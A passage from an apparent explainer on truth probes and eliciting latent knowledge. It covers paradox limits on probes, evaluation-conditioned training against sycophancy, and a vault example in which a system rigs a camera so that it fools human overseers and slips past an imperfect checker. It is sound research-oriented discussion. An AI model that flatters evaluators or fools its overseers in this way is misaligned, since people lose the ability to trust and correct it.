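| FALSE | Yes, because the output is FALSE | No |

The argument applies to any probe, whether it uses one direction or a large neural network. The argument requires only a language, such as English, that can describe the probe and its output.

Jansma tested a simple probe for Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 statements, on paradoxical sentences. The probe was 94 percent accurate on 36 new ordinary statements, but its scores for the paradoxical sentences followed no clear pattern. It correctly scored "This sentence is written in English" as true, a sentence that refers to itself but is not paradoxical.

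Degrees of truth between 0 and 1 solve only part of the problem. If "This sentence is not true" has truth score x, it should also have truth score 1 − x, so x = 0.5. But no score works for "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". If its score were below 0.5, the sentence would be completely true and should score 1. If its score were 0.5 or more, it would be false and should score 0.

The argument has almost no consequences for ordinary factual statements. It guarantees an error on a sentence about the probe's own verdict, but not on "Paris is in France". People face the same limit. If Ann has to reply yes or no to "Will Ann answer no to this question?", she will be wrong, but she can still know where Paris is. A probe that could also output "no verdict" would avoid the contradiction by leaving Jansma's sentence unclassified. Such sentences could matter occasionally, for example if someone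 asks a model whether a lie detector will flag its next answer.

Jansma does not claim truth probes are useless, and notes that mathematics has progressed despite similar limits. The results on layers, instructions and conversations are much stronger evidence against a single truth direction, because they involve plain facts. The disagreement in the vault example is also about a plain fact, whether a diamond is in a room.

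### Why training might favour the honest reader

Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible that a reader trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason, which is that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. If a model already has a well-developed concept of truth, applying it may be simpler than learning when a particular evaluator makes mistakes.

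In 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues, strong models trained on the answers of weaker ones corrected some of the weaker models' errors. The strong models did better still if they first trained on unlabelled material related to the task, perhaps because this made the relevant concept more prominent. The quirky models are also encouraging, because the best probes mostly kept tracking the truth where it differed from the model's output. But those probes had to distinguish the truth from the model's own output, whereas in the vault example a probe must distinguish it from the opinion of a person who has been fooled.

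Simplicity can also favour the wrong answer because, as Harris and colleagues point out, some evaluator mistakes are easy to learn, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user. They propose describing the evaluator, including its flaws, in the prompt during training, and then describing a perfect evaluator when people use the model. A model that has learned to imitate whichever evaluator the prompt describes, by giving the answers that evaluator would reward, should then give true answers.

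In a small experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting it earned 0.5 to 1.5 points, depending on how easily the evaluator was swayed. Without descriptions of the evaluator, the trained models were right 51.5 percent of the time. When they were given descriptions, and the one at the end was of an evaluator who could not be swayed, their average accuracy was 73.8 percent. But only six of the nine training runs learned to follow the descriptions.

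The setting was also much easier than the vault. Training rewarded the truth more than flattery whenever flattering the evaluator earned less than 1 point, so the models had already seen cases that favored honest answers. Harris and colleagues knew the evaluator's flaw and could describe it exactly. On one-digit sums, the true answer is the one a careful person would reach, so the experiment cannot show whether a model would take "a perfect evaluator" to mean one who knows everything or one who only reasons well from what people can see.

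An imperfect reader can be useful, but how useful depends on how the developers choose the cases it checks. Suppose that 100 of the vault system's 10,000 plans involve rigging the camera, and that a reader catches 90 of them with no false alarms. If the developers choose a plan at random from the 9,910 that pass, the chance of a rigged camera falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. But the system searches for the plan whose predicted images people will like best. If the ten plans the reader missed produce the images people like best, the system will choose one of them every time.
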